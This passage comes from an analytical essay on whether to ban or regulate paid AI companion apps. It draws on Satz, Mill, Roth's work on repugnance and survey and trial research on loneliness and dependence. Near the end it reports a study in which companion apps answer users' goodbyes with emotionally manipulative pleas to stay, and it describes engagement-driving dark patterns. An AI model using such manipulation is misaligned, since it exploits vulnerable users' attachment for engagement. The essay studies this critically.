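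The third step is a causal hypothesis that Satz says researchers have largely left untested. If it is false, she sees no good reason to think prostitution itself is especially troubling, though the poverty and violence around it would still be. She treats prostitution differently from nursing and cleaning, where women also often serve men, because prostitutes are stigmatised and face far more rape and violence. Satz cites a death rate among prostitutes about six times that of comparable women. If sex became ordinary work, employers might also add it to other jobs, putting pressure on women who didn't want to do it.

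Much of this does not apply when the service is a chatbot. There is no worker to assault, and a secretary's employer gains no new excuse to ask her for sex. But the chatbot could still present an image of women that affects people outside the trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex Markets* describes the philosopher Anne Eaton's similar argument that pornography shapes attitudes especially well because it makes women's subordination sexually pleasurable. A chatbot might shape attitudes more effectively than a film, since the user takes part and the character adapts.

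Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, make the fullest case that the argument applies even when there is no worker. An AI girlfriend can't reject her user, and the firm designs her to please him. He chooses her body and personality and can delete her and start again. They call his position "relational invulnerability". On their account, the product presents a romantic partner as a tool that someone owns and can replace, which ranks real women below men. They compare it to racist propaganda, which wrongs the people it caricatures even if no reader goes on to mistreat them.

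If they are right, the wrong doesn't depend on any effect on users. They concede that data on such effects are lacking. Their argument differs in this respect from Satz's, which requires such an effect. It applies equally to free apps, as does Muldoon and Parke's complaint about stereotypes.

In *Is There a Proper Scope for Markets?*, a reply to Satz, Marc Fleurbaey (2023) discusses paid care and observes that an employer who expects obedience from a live-in servant picks up dangerous cues about how to treat people. An AI companion that never refuses could give its user similar cues. But a servant is a person, and users may distinguish an AI companion from a person as easily as most players of violent games distinguish the game from real life.

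Whether the characters are mostly female also depends on the app. Among the five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, Linky mainly offered profiles of highly sexualised women. On Character.AI, users write the characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found that the character in intimate role-play there was typically a young man with more power than the user, such as a boss or a mafia boyfriend. The study analysed 2,468 character descriptions, some from the most popular chatbots and some from a random sample. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) examined the opening messages of 2.1 million characters and found that they often cast the user as weaker and more feminine than the others in the scene.

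Paid AI boyfriends are a weaker counterexample to Satz than they first seem. Her argument relies on there being no practice in which men serve women's desires. A woman who pays for an AI boyfriend seems to have one, but the mafia boyfriend gives the orders, so the story keeps the old hierarchy even though a woman may have written it for her own pleasure. Romantic fiction has long sold the same story, and few people would ban it. Both studies analysed what creators wrote, not how the conversations went, so neither can show whether anyone's attitudes changed.

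Some of the stereotyping may come from the models. Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, gave language models gendered partner roles and tested their implicit associations, their emotional responses and their tendency to agree with the user. The roles changed the models' answers significantly, and in some situations the changes followed stereotypes. A firm could test for this and reduce it without closing the service or changing how it charges.

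Satz lists the research needed to support her claim about prostitution, including a comparison between men who buy sex and men who don't. Comparing men who use girlfriend chatbots with men who don't would be a start, but it couldn't show whether the chatbots change men's attitudes, because men who already think badly of women may be more likely to want an obedient girlfriend. A trial that gave some people access to the chatbots and followed everyone's attitudes over time would be better.

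Even if such a trial found an effect, Satz's conclusion about prostitution is fairly permissive. For countries with a safety net and effective protection against abuse, she leans towards decriminalisation, with age limits, better information and a ban on brokers. Her reasons include the harm that a black market does to prostitutes, which has no counterpart for chatbots. But the ban on brokers would give women more control over their own work, which closing a chatbot firm would not do. Semrau's button also applies in reverse here, because closing the chatbots could be worse for women if some users would otherwise pay for sex with women who have few other choices.

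### Should adults be free to choose badly?

Most adults who use an AI companion harm nobody else. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce a competent adult, though he exempted children from this principle. He thought adults usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and that people develop by making choices, including poor ones. In his example, others may stop a man from stepping onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, they should warn him and let him decide.

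On that view, a firm might have to warn people that they may become attached to an AI companion and that its price may rise, but an adult who understands the warning is free to subscribe. Brennan and Jaworski would agree, though Semrau points out that their position still leaves room for rules about how a product is sold.

Satz shares much of this distrust of paternalism. She objects to Radin's worry about human flourishing because we tolerate many markets that don't make people flourish, such as the one in fatty food. In her Titanic example, every passenger is well informed and could afford first class, but some still choose a cheaper ticket without a place in a lifeboat. Satz doesn't think that protecting them from their own choice is a strong reason to forbid it. But if people could sign away their right to a lifeboat, employers might make their staff travel that way, and somebody would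 have to push the passengers with cheaper tickets out of the boat.

A similar reason could apply to AI companions. A care home might stop arranging visits because its residents have a chatbot. Holdier and Weirich ask whether offering software to isolated people is another form of abandonment. A rule guaranteeing residents some human company would protect them from decisions other people make for them, and they could still use the chatbot.

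One reply to Mill is that some heavy users aren't doing what they themselves want. A man might decide at noon to stop after an hour and still be talking to his AI companion at two in the morning. Mill trusts the adult's judgement, but this man has made two conflicting judgements, and it isn't obvious that the later one deserves more respect. Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 Reddit posts about what users called their addiction to Character.AI. The posters were self-selected, so the sample can't show how common the problem is, but it does include people who consider their own use a problem. The least intrusive remedy is a limit that the user sets in advance and can lift only after a day's delay, which overrides nobody's considered choice. A long evening of chat isn't evidence of a problem, however, and the limit helps only users who admit they have one.

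The other reply concerns sellers who create the weakness they profit from. Hicks quotes a fitting definition from the philosopher Hallie Liberto. Under it, one person wrongfully exploits another by extracting a benefit to the other's detriment, when the other accepts the terms only because of a vulnerability towards the exploiter and that vulnerability is part of what makes the act wrong. A lonely customer was lonely before using the service, but the firm helped create their attachment to a particular persona and then sets the price of keeping it.

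Rauh and colleagues provide the best evidence here that firms design companion apps to manipulate users. They created accounts on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi and followed a fixed script from sign-up to cancelling a subscription. Two researchers then independently marked each app's "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the firm at the user's expense. All five apps had a substantial number aimed at increasing spending or use. The team counted 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information alone. Linky offered slot-machine games and daily tasks, and sent messages from strangers who appeared to be human. Replika's sign-up survey asked about the user's desires and mental health. Nomi had no games, levels or shop, which suggests that a firm can sell a companion without them. The researchers did not measure how these designs affect users' behaviour, so the study is better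 evidence of manipulative design than of serious harm.

Mill thought the state had to tolerate gambling and drinking, but he was much less sure that it had to tolerate people who made a living by promoting them. He accepted that drink-sellers' interest in promoting excessive drinking was a real evil that could justify restrictions on the trade. For adults, a rule against slot machines in a companion app is much easier to defend than a ban on the companion, because the rule stops the seller from manipulating buyers but leaves them free to talk to whatever they like.

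### An invented example

This example uses made-up figures to show how the choice between a ban, a design rule and doing nothing depends on a few quantities.

Suppose a companion app has 1,000 subscribers. For 900 of them, it is worth $15 a month more than it costs. The other 100 are heavy users, who each lose the equivalent of $200 a month in money, sleep and neglected friends. Banning the service would end the ordinary users' gains and the losses of 40 heavy users, but the other 60 would move to an unregulated supplier and lose the equivalent of $300 a month each. A design rule could instead halve the heavy users' losses and leave each ordinary user $1 a month worse off.

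| Policy | Ordinary users | Heavy users | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 900 × $15 = $13,500 gain | 100 × $200 = $20,000 loss | $6,500 loss |
| Service ban, nobody moves | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Service ban, 60 heavy users move | $0 | 60 × $300 = $18,000 loss | $18,000 loss |
| Design rule | 900 × $14 = $12,600 gain | 100 × $100 = $10,000 loss | $2,600 gain |

On these figures, the app does more harm than good, but banning it nearly triples the loss. Doing nothing costs $6,500, and each heavy user who moves adds $300 to the cost of the ban. The ban is therefore better than doing nothing only if fewer than about 22 heavy users move ($6,500 / $300 ≈ 21.7). Estimating how many would move requires evidence from past bans.

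Even if nobody moves, the ban can't beat this design rule, because the best total the ban can reach is zero. But this assumes the rule works as well as it does in the example. If it cut heavy users' losses by only a tenth, the total would be a loss of $5,400, which is a little better than doing nothing but worse than a ban under which fewer than 18 people moved. The rule has to remove at least 37% of heavy users' losses to match a ban that everyone obeys.

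Satz would probably object to adding the columns together, because hundreds of other people's pleasant evenings don't make up for a heavy user falling below a decent minimum. If only the heavy users' losses count, doing nothing costs $20,000, the ban costs $18,000 if 60 people move, and the design rule costs $10,000. The ban now beats doing nothing even if 60 people move, and it would beat the design rule too if no more than 33 did.

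A follower of Mill would object to counting a $200 loss for each heavy user, because someone has to decide that the user is worse off, and the user may disagree. If half of the 100 heavy users are enthusiasts who break even, the losses without a ban fall to $10,000 and the app does $3,500 more good than harm. A ban would then make things worse even if no users moved elsewhere.

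## Is public disapproval a reason to ban a sale?

In 1998, Californians voted 60% to 40% to ban the sale of horsemeat for people to eat. Most voters didn't want anyone to eat horse. The vote had nothing to do with food safety, and people could still sell horsemeat as pet food. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) opens with this vote because disapproval is almost the only explanation for it.

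Many people feel much the same about AI companions. They will never use one and lose nothing when somebody else does, but they still think nobody should sell them. A legislature that can't point to a harm has to decide whether to give that opinion any weight.

### What Roth means by repugnance

Roth distinguishes repugnance from disgust. In a 2026 interview with Thought Economics, he observes that no restaurant serves drinks made from someone else's saliva, because nobody would order one. The question of a ban comes up only when some people want the thing. People who object to a repugnant transaction often can't tell that it has happened unless somebody tells them. Roth traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1780 used "antipathy" for disapproval that doesn't depend on how an action affects the happiness of the people involved.

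Roth, who designs markets, found that public disapproval limited what he could build as much as technology or cost did. In the debate about paying kidney donors, explaining the gains from trade hasn't won people over, although economists tend to assume that a clear enough explanation will.

He also found repugnance hard to predict. Several governments have banned dwarf tossing, in which a large person pays to throw a small one. Yet wife carrying, in which large men race over obstacles with small women on their backs, has a world championship. Politicians denounced a proposed US prediction market in terrorist attacks as a trade in death, while other prediction markets thrived. Vendors who pay kickbacks to a company's purchasing agents commit a crime, but airlines may give frequent-flyer miles to employees who book flights at their employer's expense. It would have been hard to guess which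 of these would cause outrage, so a firm can't be sure how the public will react to a new kind of AI service.

### When money is the problem, and when it is only easier to ban

Some things that people admire as gifts become repugnant once somebody pays for them. Kidneys are the standard example. Roth also mentions human eggs, which women in Massachusetts and California could sell for fertilisation in 2007 but only donate for research. He sorts the worries about payment into three kinds: that a price turns something into an object, that a large payment pressures the poor, and that one sale will lead to worse ones. The worry about pressure on the poor hardly applies to AI companions, which have no human seller.

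But a law against payment doesn't always reflect an objection to payment. Roth remarks that supporters of California's horsemeat law objected to people eating horse at all, even at home, but restaurants are easier to regulate than home kitchens. The objection is clearer in a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2006, which would have prohibited donating horses for human consumption as well as selling them.

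Similarly, a legislature that disliked AI companions altogether might ban subscriptions simply because payments, unlike private chats, leave records. Supporters who would object just as much to a free companion need a reason to ban the service itself.

### Disapproval changes, in both directions

Life insurance struck many people in the early 1800s as a bet on somebody's death. Part of the objection was practical, because a stranger who held a policy on your life would profit if you died. Lawmakers therefore limited who could benefit from a policy. In 1911, US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes still warned that a policy held by someone with no stake in the insured person's life created "a sinister counter interest" in that person's death. Life insurance became ordinary, but the rule against its most dangerous form remained.

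Charging interest on loans was also once widely considered repugnant. Most countries now accept it, though common interpretations of Islamic law prohibit it and many American states still cap the rate.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is the closest of these cases to AI, because a new technology provoked the objection. Roth recalls that James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, told Congress that "all hell will break loose" if IVF went ahead. The first IVF baby was born in 1978. By 2010, when Robert Edwards won a Nobel Prize for developing the technique, millions of people had been born through assisted reproduction. Roth reports that the Vatican's spokesman on bioethics called the award "completely out of order", because clinics discard embryos or leave them in storage. Most people had got used to IVF, but those who believed that it killed embryos had no reason to change their minds.

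The public doesn't always become more accepting of a trade. Europeans once commonly paid for their passage to America by agreeing to years of servitude, a contract no American court would now enforce. Slavery was also once a legal trade. Disapproval of AI companions could fade, as it did for life insurance, or harden, as it did for servitude, and we can't tell which from how strong it is now.

### What Americans object to in AI

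Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate objections to AI that better technology would remove from those that would remain. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Respondents rated each occupation in their sample twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought using AI in the job was wrong in itself.

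*Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025) reports that the public supported automating 30% of occupations with existing AI and 58% with the imagined AI. About 12% of occupations stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. Clergy scored highest for moral repugnance, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored 2.17. Allwork.Space (2026) adds artists and funeral services to the jobs people most wanted to keep human, and reports that about 94% supported AI that assists workers.

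On average, about 25 people rated each occupation, so the order of the top few could easily differ in another sample. The survey asked about replacing workers, and a respondent who doesn't want a machine to take a family therapist's job may have no objection to a lonely person chatting with an AI at night, when no therapist is available.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults about 100 uses of AI. Each person saw 12 of them. For each use, they ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Some of the results bear directly on companions, griefbots and persuasion.

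| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with an AI by text or voice | 2.11 | 46% | 23% | 19% | 91% |
| Leaving an AI version of yourself to talk to others after your death | 2.42 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 92% |
| Relying on AI to decide how to vote | 2.11 | 67% | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| Relying on an AI psychologist as your main support | 3.14 | 81% | 35% | 4% | 42% |
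| Relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 4% | 58% |

The public dislikes AI romance about as much as it dislikes letting AI choose a vote, but for different reasons. Two thirds call the voting advice risky. Fewer than half call the romance risky, but nearly everyone calls it unnatural. The griefbot in the table is one that people make of themselves, so its low rating can't be due to the dead person's lack of consent.

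The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses. For personal uses, Eriksson and colleagues fitted an equation that starts at an acceptability of 3.90. If everyone ticks a quality, the equation adds 2.72 for benefit, or subtracts 1.59 for unnaturalness, 1.16 for dishonesty, 1.04 for risk and 0.11 for reduced accountability. Using the percentages of people who ticked each quality, it predicts an acceptability of about 2.4 for romance by text or voice and about 4.2 for crisis support. Perceived benefit accounts for more than half of that gap, unnaturalness for over a quarter and risk for only about 5%.

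The equation may not describe causes, since people who already dislike a use may tick the bad qualities to match. When the researchers corrected for this by averaging the views of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, the five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation, leaving more than half unexplained. If the equation does describe causes, good evidence that companions help people would raise companions' acceptability more than safety features would.

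Other research suggests that some people object to AI as such. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications. Marginal Revolution's post *The moralization of artificial intelligence* lists these as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed them outright. Most of these opponents said that the AI was wrong everywhere, no matter how much it was used, and that they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. One general attitude to AI explained the answers better than separate attitudes to each application.

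The researchers gave some of the participants a task 75 and 573 days later in which using AI would help. A participant who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less. People seem to act on their moral objections to AI even when it means giving up useful help.

These results are compatible with Eriksson's. His team explained why people judge some uses more harshly than others, and Oldemburgo de Mello's team explained why some people object to more uses than others do. But the results make a poll about companions harder to interpret, because someone who also opposes AI art and AI legal tools may be objecting to AI in general more than to companions in particular. All three surveys were American, and *Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, 2026) found that these fears vary from country to country.

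None of these researchers asked whether payment makes a difference. A future study could test this by describing the same companion to three groups, as a free service to the first, a subscription to the second, and a free service that inserts advertisements into its conversation to the third. If all three groups objected equally, public opinion would not support banning only the sale rather than the service itself.

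### Opinion and law often part ways

Laws may differ from public opinion even where polls are clear. Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States about prostitution, surrogacy and global kidney exchange, which matches patients and donors from richer and poorer countries without anyone buying a kidney. Prostitution was the only one of the three that Germany and Spain allowed, and the only one that the United States and the Philippines banned. Yet majorities in all four countries wanted surrogacy and global kidney exchange to be legal. A summary by the Cato Institute puts support for both above 60% in every country.

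Roth's explanation, in the case of payments to kidney donors, is that opponents feel more strongly than supporters. Most Americans mildly favour more generosity to donors but seldom think about it, so a candidate who campaigned on it would attract fierce attacks and few extra votes. The politics of AI companions could follow the same pattern, because a committed minority opposes AI on principle and many users would be reluctant to tell a legislator that they have an AI companion. A ban might therefore pass without majority support, or a majority's dislike might never become law because too few people care enough.

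Business interests can also exploit repugnance. Roth suggests that insurers did this when they opposed investors who buy life insurance policies from dying people. Friis and Riley found that the occupations the public wants to protect from AI tend to pay more. A therapists' association that campaigned against therapy chatbots might be right about the danger, but it would also be protecting its members' income.

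### Does disapproval count in itself?

The classic defence of the view that public disapproval is a reason for a ban came from the English judge Patrick Devlin. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that Britain stop punishing private homosexual acts between consenting adults, arguing that some private morality is not the law's business. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture, later published in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). His argument has four steps.

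1. A society is a community of ideas as well as a group of people, and some of those ideas are moral.
2. If the shared morality breaks down, the society can break down with it.
3. A society may use the law to defend itself against anything that threatens its existence, as it does with treason.
4. So no area of private conduct is beyond the law's reach in principle, although in practice the law should tolerate as much as it can.

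Devlin's test was whether an ordinary juror, after careful thought, would find the practice intolerable. He didn't think a bare majority or a passing dislike was enough. For AI companions, the best version of his argument would be that a shared belief in love and loyalty between people holds families and neighbourhoods together. If enough people came to see a purchased persona as an equally good partner, fewer would be willing to marry, raise children or sit with a sick friend, and this would affect even those who never bought one.

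The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence for the second step. Moral beliefs change all the time, and societies usually survive. The history of lending at interest and IVF supports Hart, since people changed their minds about both and society didn't collapse. Hart also argued that if the distress of knowing that others were doing wrong counted as a harm, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded, which would leave them little freedom.

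Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, accepted that a community's morality might matter but denied that every strong feeling is part of it. He thought a moral position needs a reason that the person holding it is willing to apply to other cases. Someone who condemns AI romance as unnatural but accepts IVF and pacemakers needs to explain what makes the romance different. The AI's inability to return the user's love would be a better reason, though characters in novels can't return a reader's love either.

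The survey in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) doesn't settle whether opponents of AI meet Dworkin's standard, because a stubborn prejudice and a sound principle produce the same survey answers. To tell them apart, we have to examine the reasons people give. Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a refusal to bargain over AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is. Most people would still oppose slavery if someone showed that it raised output, and they would be right. A summary reposted by Marginal Revolution therefore goes too far when it treats an opponent who would not change their mind as someone who is feeling rather than thinking.

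The dignity argument is a narrower alternative to Devlin's. After the French Interior Ministry called for an end to dwarf tossing in 1991, several towns banned it, and a performer who earned his living from it sued. He won at first, but France's Council of State upheld the bans in 1995, ruling that the practice affronted human dignity. He complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The committee sided with France. Roth reads both bodies as treating dignity as a public good, like clean air, which one person can damage for everyone else.

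The best argument for this view is the possible harm to other people with dwarfism. Drinkers who get used to throwing a performer for fun may also treat others with dwarfism as a joke, although only the performer consented. The weakness is that officials decided what the performer's dignity required and overruled him, and he lost his job as a result.

The dignity argument is strongest when a product represents real people, because an AI companion has no dignity to lose unless it turns out to have a mind. A sexual chatbot built to look and sound like a particular schoolteacher degrades her whether or not her pupils ever see it. Holdier and Weirich make the same type of argument about a whole group when they object that AI girlfriends rank women below men. As with dwarf tossing, the affront is the same whether or not anyone pays, so the dignity argument supports a service ban.

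### Does it count as evidence of harm?

The bioethicist Leon Kass defended repugnance as "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it." Krawiec (2022), who quotes him in *Markets, repugnance, and externalities*, is doubtful, but Kass's idea is sensible because people often notice that something is wrong before they can explain it. A mother who feels uneasy about her son's nightly talks with a chatbot may have noticed changes in him that no researcher has measured. If millions of people share a reaction to a new product, somebody should investigate.

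Public disapproval is stronger evidence of harm when it comes from people in a position to know, such as parents and partners of heavy users. Most of Eriksson's respondents weren't in that position, since their average experience of AI romance was 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to none. Across personal uses of AI, people with more experience were typically more accepting (median correlation 0.34). They may have learned that the use was harmless, or tried it because they never objected to it.

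Across all 100 uses, people who found a use acceptable and people who didn't gave fairly similar answers about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but much less similar answers about which were beneficial (0.20). So a trial measuring whether companions leave users better off would address the dispute over them more directly than another poll.

Krawiec examines a similar prediction about older markets, that a trade in sex or surrogacy would damage relationships throughout society. Critics could have tested this by comparing countries and American states, whose laws have differed widely for decades, but she finds that they haven't produced the evidence. She quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who remarks that people still seem to fall in love in the Netherlands and Germany, where prostitution is legal, and the legal scholar Nathan Oman, who says that a generation of surrogacy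 contracts hasn't brought the future that Radin feared.

Her other explanation is that people in contested markets work to protect the values at stake. Egg sellers and clinics, for example, call the sale a "donation". Users of companion apps may do something similar when they describe the app as practice for dating or keep it secret from a spouse. Both suggest that they still think a human relationship is the real thing.

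The lack of evidence counts against predictions of disaster. It counts less against the claim that a market makes people slightly colder to each other, because such a small change would be hard to detect among all the other differences between the Netherlands and Nevada. Disapproval therefore gives a legislature a good reason to fund research and perhaps to act cautiously for a year or two. Once the results come in, the legislature should rely on them instead of the poll.

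### Does it only limit which rules can work?

Roth mostly treats disapproval as a fact that rule-makers have to deal with. In *Moral Economics* (2026), he argues that both markets and bans need social support. A ban works best when ordinary people help to enforce it. Someone who heard that you wanted to hire a killer might well call the police, he says in *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy*, but few people would call if they heard that you wanted to buy heroin.

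He also asks people to say whether they oppose a sale on principle or because of its consequences. Those who oppose it on principle think the transaction is wrong whatever its effects, while those who oppose it for its consequences expect a ban to prevent a harm and should reconsider if it doesn't. Most public arguments shift between the two. For example, someone who says that AI companions make people lonely, but dismisses a study that finds the opposite, probably opposed them on principle all along.

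This approach lets people agree on a rule for a trade even if they will never agree on whether the trade is moral. Sandel objects that Roth doesn't ask which instances of repugnance are unthinking prejudice and which deserve respect. He has a point, because in a town where most people found interracial marriage repugnant, a ban would have plenty of social support and would still be unjust. We can use social support to judge whether a rule would work, but we need another argument to justify having it.

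A ban on AI companions would most need the support of their users, who would have to obey it. Other people are unlikely to see a private chat on someone's phone, so neighbours can't report it as they might report a brothel. The public's low opinion of AI romance comes mainly from people who don't use it, and users could ignore a ban. A rule against firms selling chat logs wouldn't require users to do anything, and they would have good reason to report a firm that broke it.

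## What do AI companions do to their users, and how much is due to how they earn money?

Evidence that AI companions make people lonelier would be a reason to restrict free companions as well as paid ones. A rule about monetisation also needs evidence that the way firms earn money makes companions worse for users. Several large studies have examined whether companions help or harm users, but there is much less evidence on how the revenue model changes those effects.

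### From a week to a year

Much of the evidence that AI companions help their users comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, some people talked to an AI companion, while others talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. In another, people talked to a companion every day for a week, and it reduced their loneliness throughout. The companion seems to have helped mainly by making people feel heard, and they tended to underestimate how much it would help. But the first experiment didn't compare the companion with spending time with a friend, and a week is too short to show whether using one makes people lose touch with their friends.

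In a longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment made a significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more did consistently worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people used it more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial also doesn't show how using one compares with not using one.

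*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to identifying a cause. The researchers took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and added or subtracted a pattern of internal activity to make its replies warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

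| Outcome | Warm models compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | 7.4 points higher | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points better | Benefit shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose, and rose faster with warm models |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell, and fell faster with warm models |
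| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Compared at the end only |
| Emotional health | No difference | Compared at the end only |
| Social health | No clear difference | Compared at the end only |

People enjoyed the warm models less as the weeks passed, yet found it harder to part from them. Kirk and colleagues call this a gap between liking something and wanting it, which psychologists also find in addiction. About 23% of participants individually showed the gap. Roughly one more person developed it for every 23 who got a warm model instead of a cold one. For 45% of participants, liking and wanting the model increased together, as happens in an ordinary friendship.

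Talking about feelings didn't help much either. After a month of it, people had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed government policy with the model, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores usually spread). But they did no worse than people who had held only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect it is more likely that people missed out on a benefit than that the conversations harmed them.

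A trial of 2,028 people would probably miss a rare but severe harm. If a companion pushed one user in 10,000 into a crisis, the trial would most likely include no such person. Eom and colleagues point to several suicides that reports have linked to companions, including that of a Florida teenager whose mother sued Character.AI. But *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users credited the app with easing their suicidal thoughts. Neither the reports nor the survey can show what would have happened to the same people without a companion.

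*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users for longer, surveying 1,182 people who used Character.AI and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, those who used it more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Both links were weak. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of about 0.02 standard deviations through less time with people, which few users would notice.

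The app may not have caused even that small loss. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to the app after they started spending less time with others for some other reason. Also, nearly two thirds of the original sample dropped out. But *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues, which found that a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships in some groups.

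### How comfort and dependence can both be true

The results of the week-long study and the year-long one are compatible. For example, a man might get home each evening with a loneliness of 50 on a 100-point scale. Talking to his AI companion lowers it to 40, so he doesn't ring a friend. After a year he has fewer friends to ring and gets home at 60, and the conversation still lowers his loneliness by 10 points. A researcher who tests him before and after each chat will find the same benefit every night, even though the chat now only brings him down to 50, the level he used to start from.

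The numbers are invented, and the outcome could be different. For example, a man who has no friends to call won't lose any by talking to a companion. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, describes the same systems intensifying users' existing emotional states, with good results for some and bad results for others.

It is hard to say who should avoid AI companions, because the people who find them most useful are often also those most at risk. According to research reviewed in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), companions are especially useful to isolated people, but heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. Not all users are isolated. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged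 or married regularly talked to a chatbot that played a romantic partner. These users have less need for a companion's comfort, and their use could harm their relationship.

### Attachment with nothing for sale

Participants in Kirk's study became attached to a model that researchers supplied for an experiment and that wasn't selling anything. They found it harder to leave and wanted more AI companionship afterwards. A companion can therefore create some dependence without a revenue model. It can also comfort people without one, since the companion in De Freitas's week-long study was a research tool too.

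Commercial firms still decide how warm their products are. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. On the scale they used for their own model, where 0 is the unaltered version and 1 the warmest, attachment peaked at 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. The median model of 2025 stood at 0.28, so a firm that made its model somewhat warmer would probably increase users' attachment to it.

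Kirk and colleagues attribute much of this trend to training. Developers commonly train models on which replies people prefer in a single conversation, which is when warmth is most appealing. Profit may explain why a firm chooses this method, but a charity that trained its companion on the same preferences would probably end up with the same product.

The trial also gave some participants a model that remembered their earlier conversations, a feature that Replika and Character.AI charge for. Participants noticed the memory, and it made the model seem a little more like a friend, but it didn't make them like the model more or improve their health. Memory may matter more after a year than after a month, but so far there's little evidence that this paid feature causes dependence.

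A ban on selling companion apps would also miss most people who use AI for company. A third of the British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship.

### Replies to a goodbye

Commercial pressure might show most clearly when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. The researchers had the AI model GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two people then judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye used emotion to keep the user there. One reply read, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Others accused the user of leaving too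 soon or hinted at a secret.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The rate averaged 43% for the three apps with advertising and 29% for the two that relied on premium extras. That fits the theory that advertising rewards longer sessions. But Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, so the averages depend heavily on which apps the researchers included. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI also offer large numbers of characters, many of them written by users, and the way those users wrote them may explain some of the clinging.

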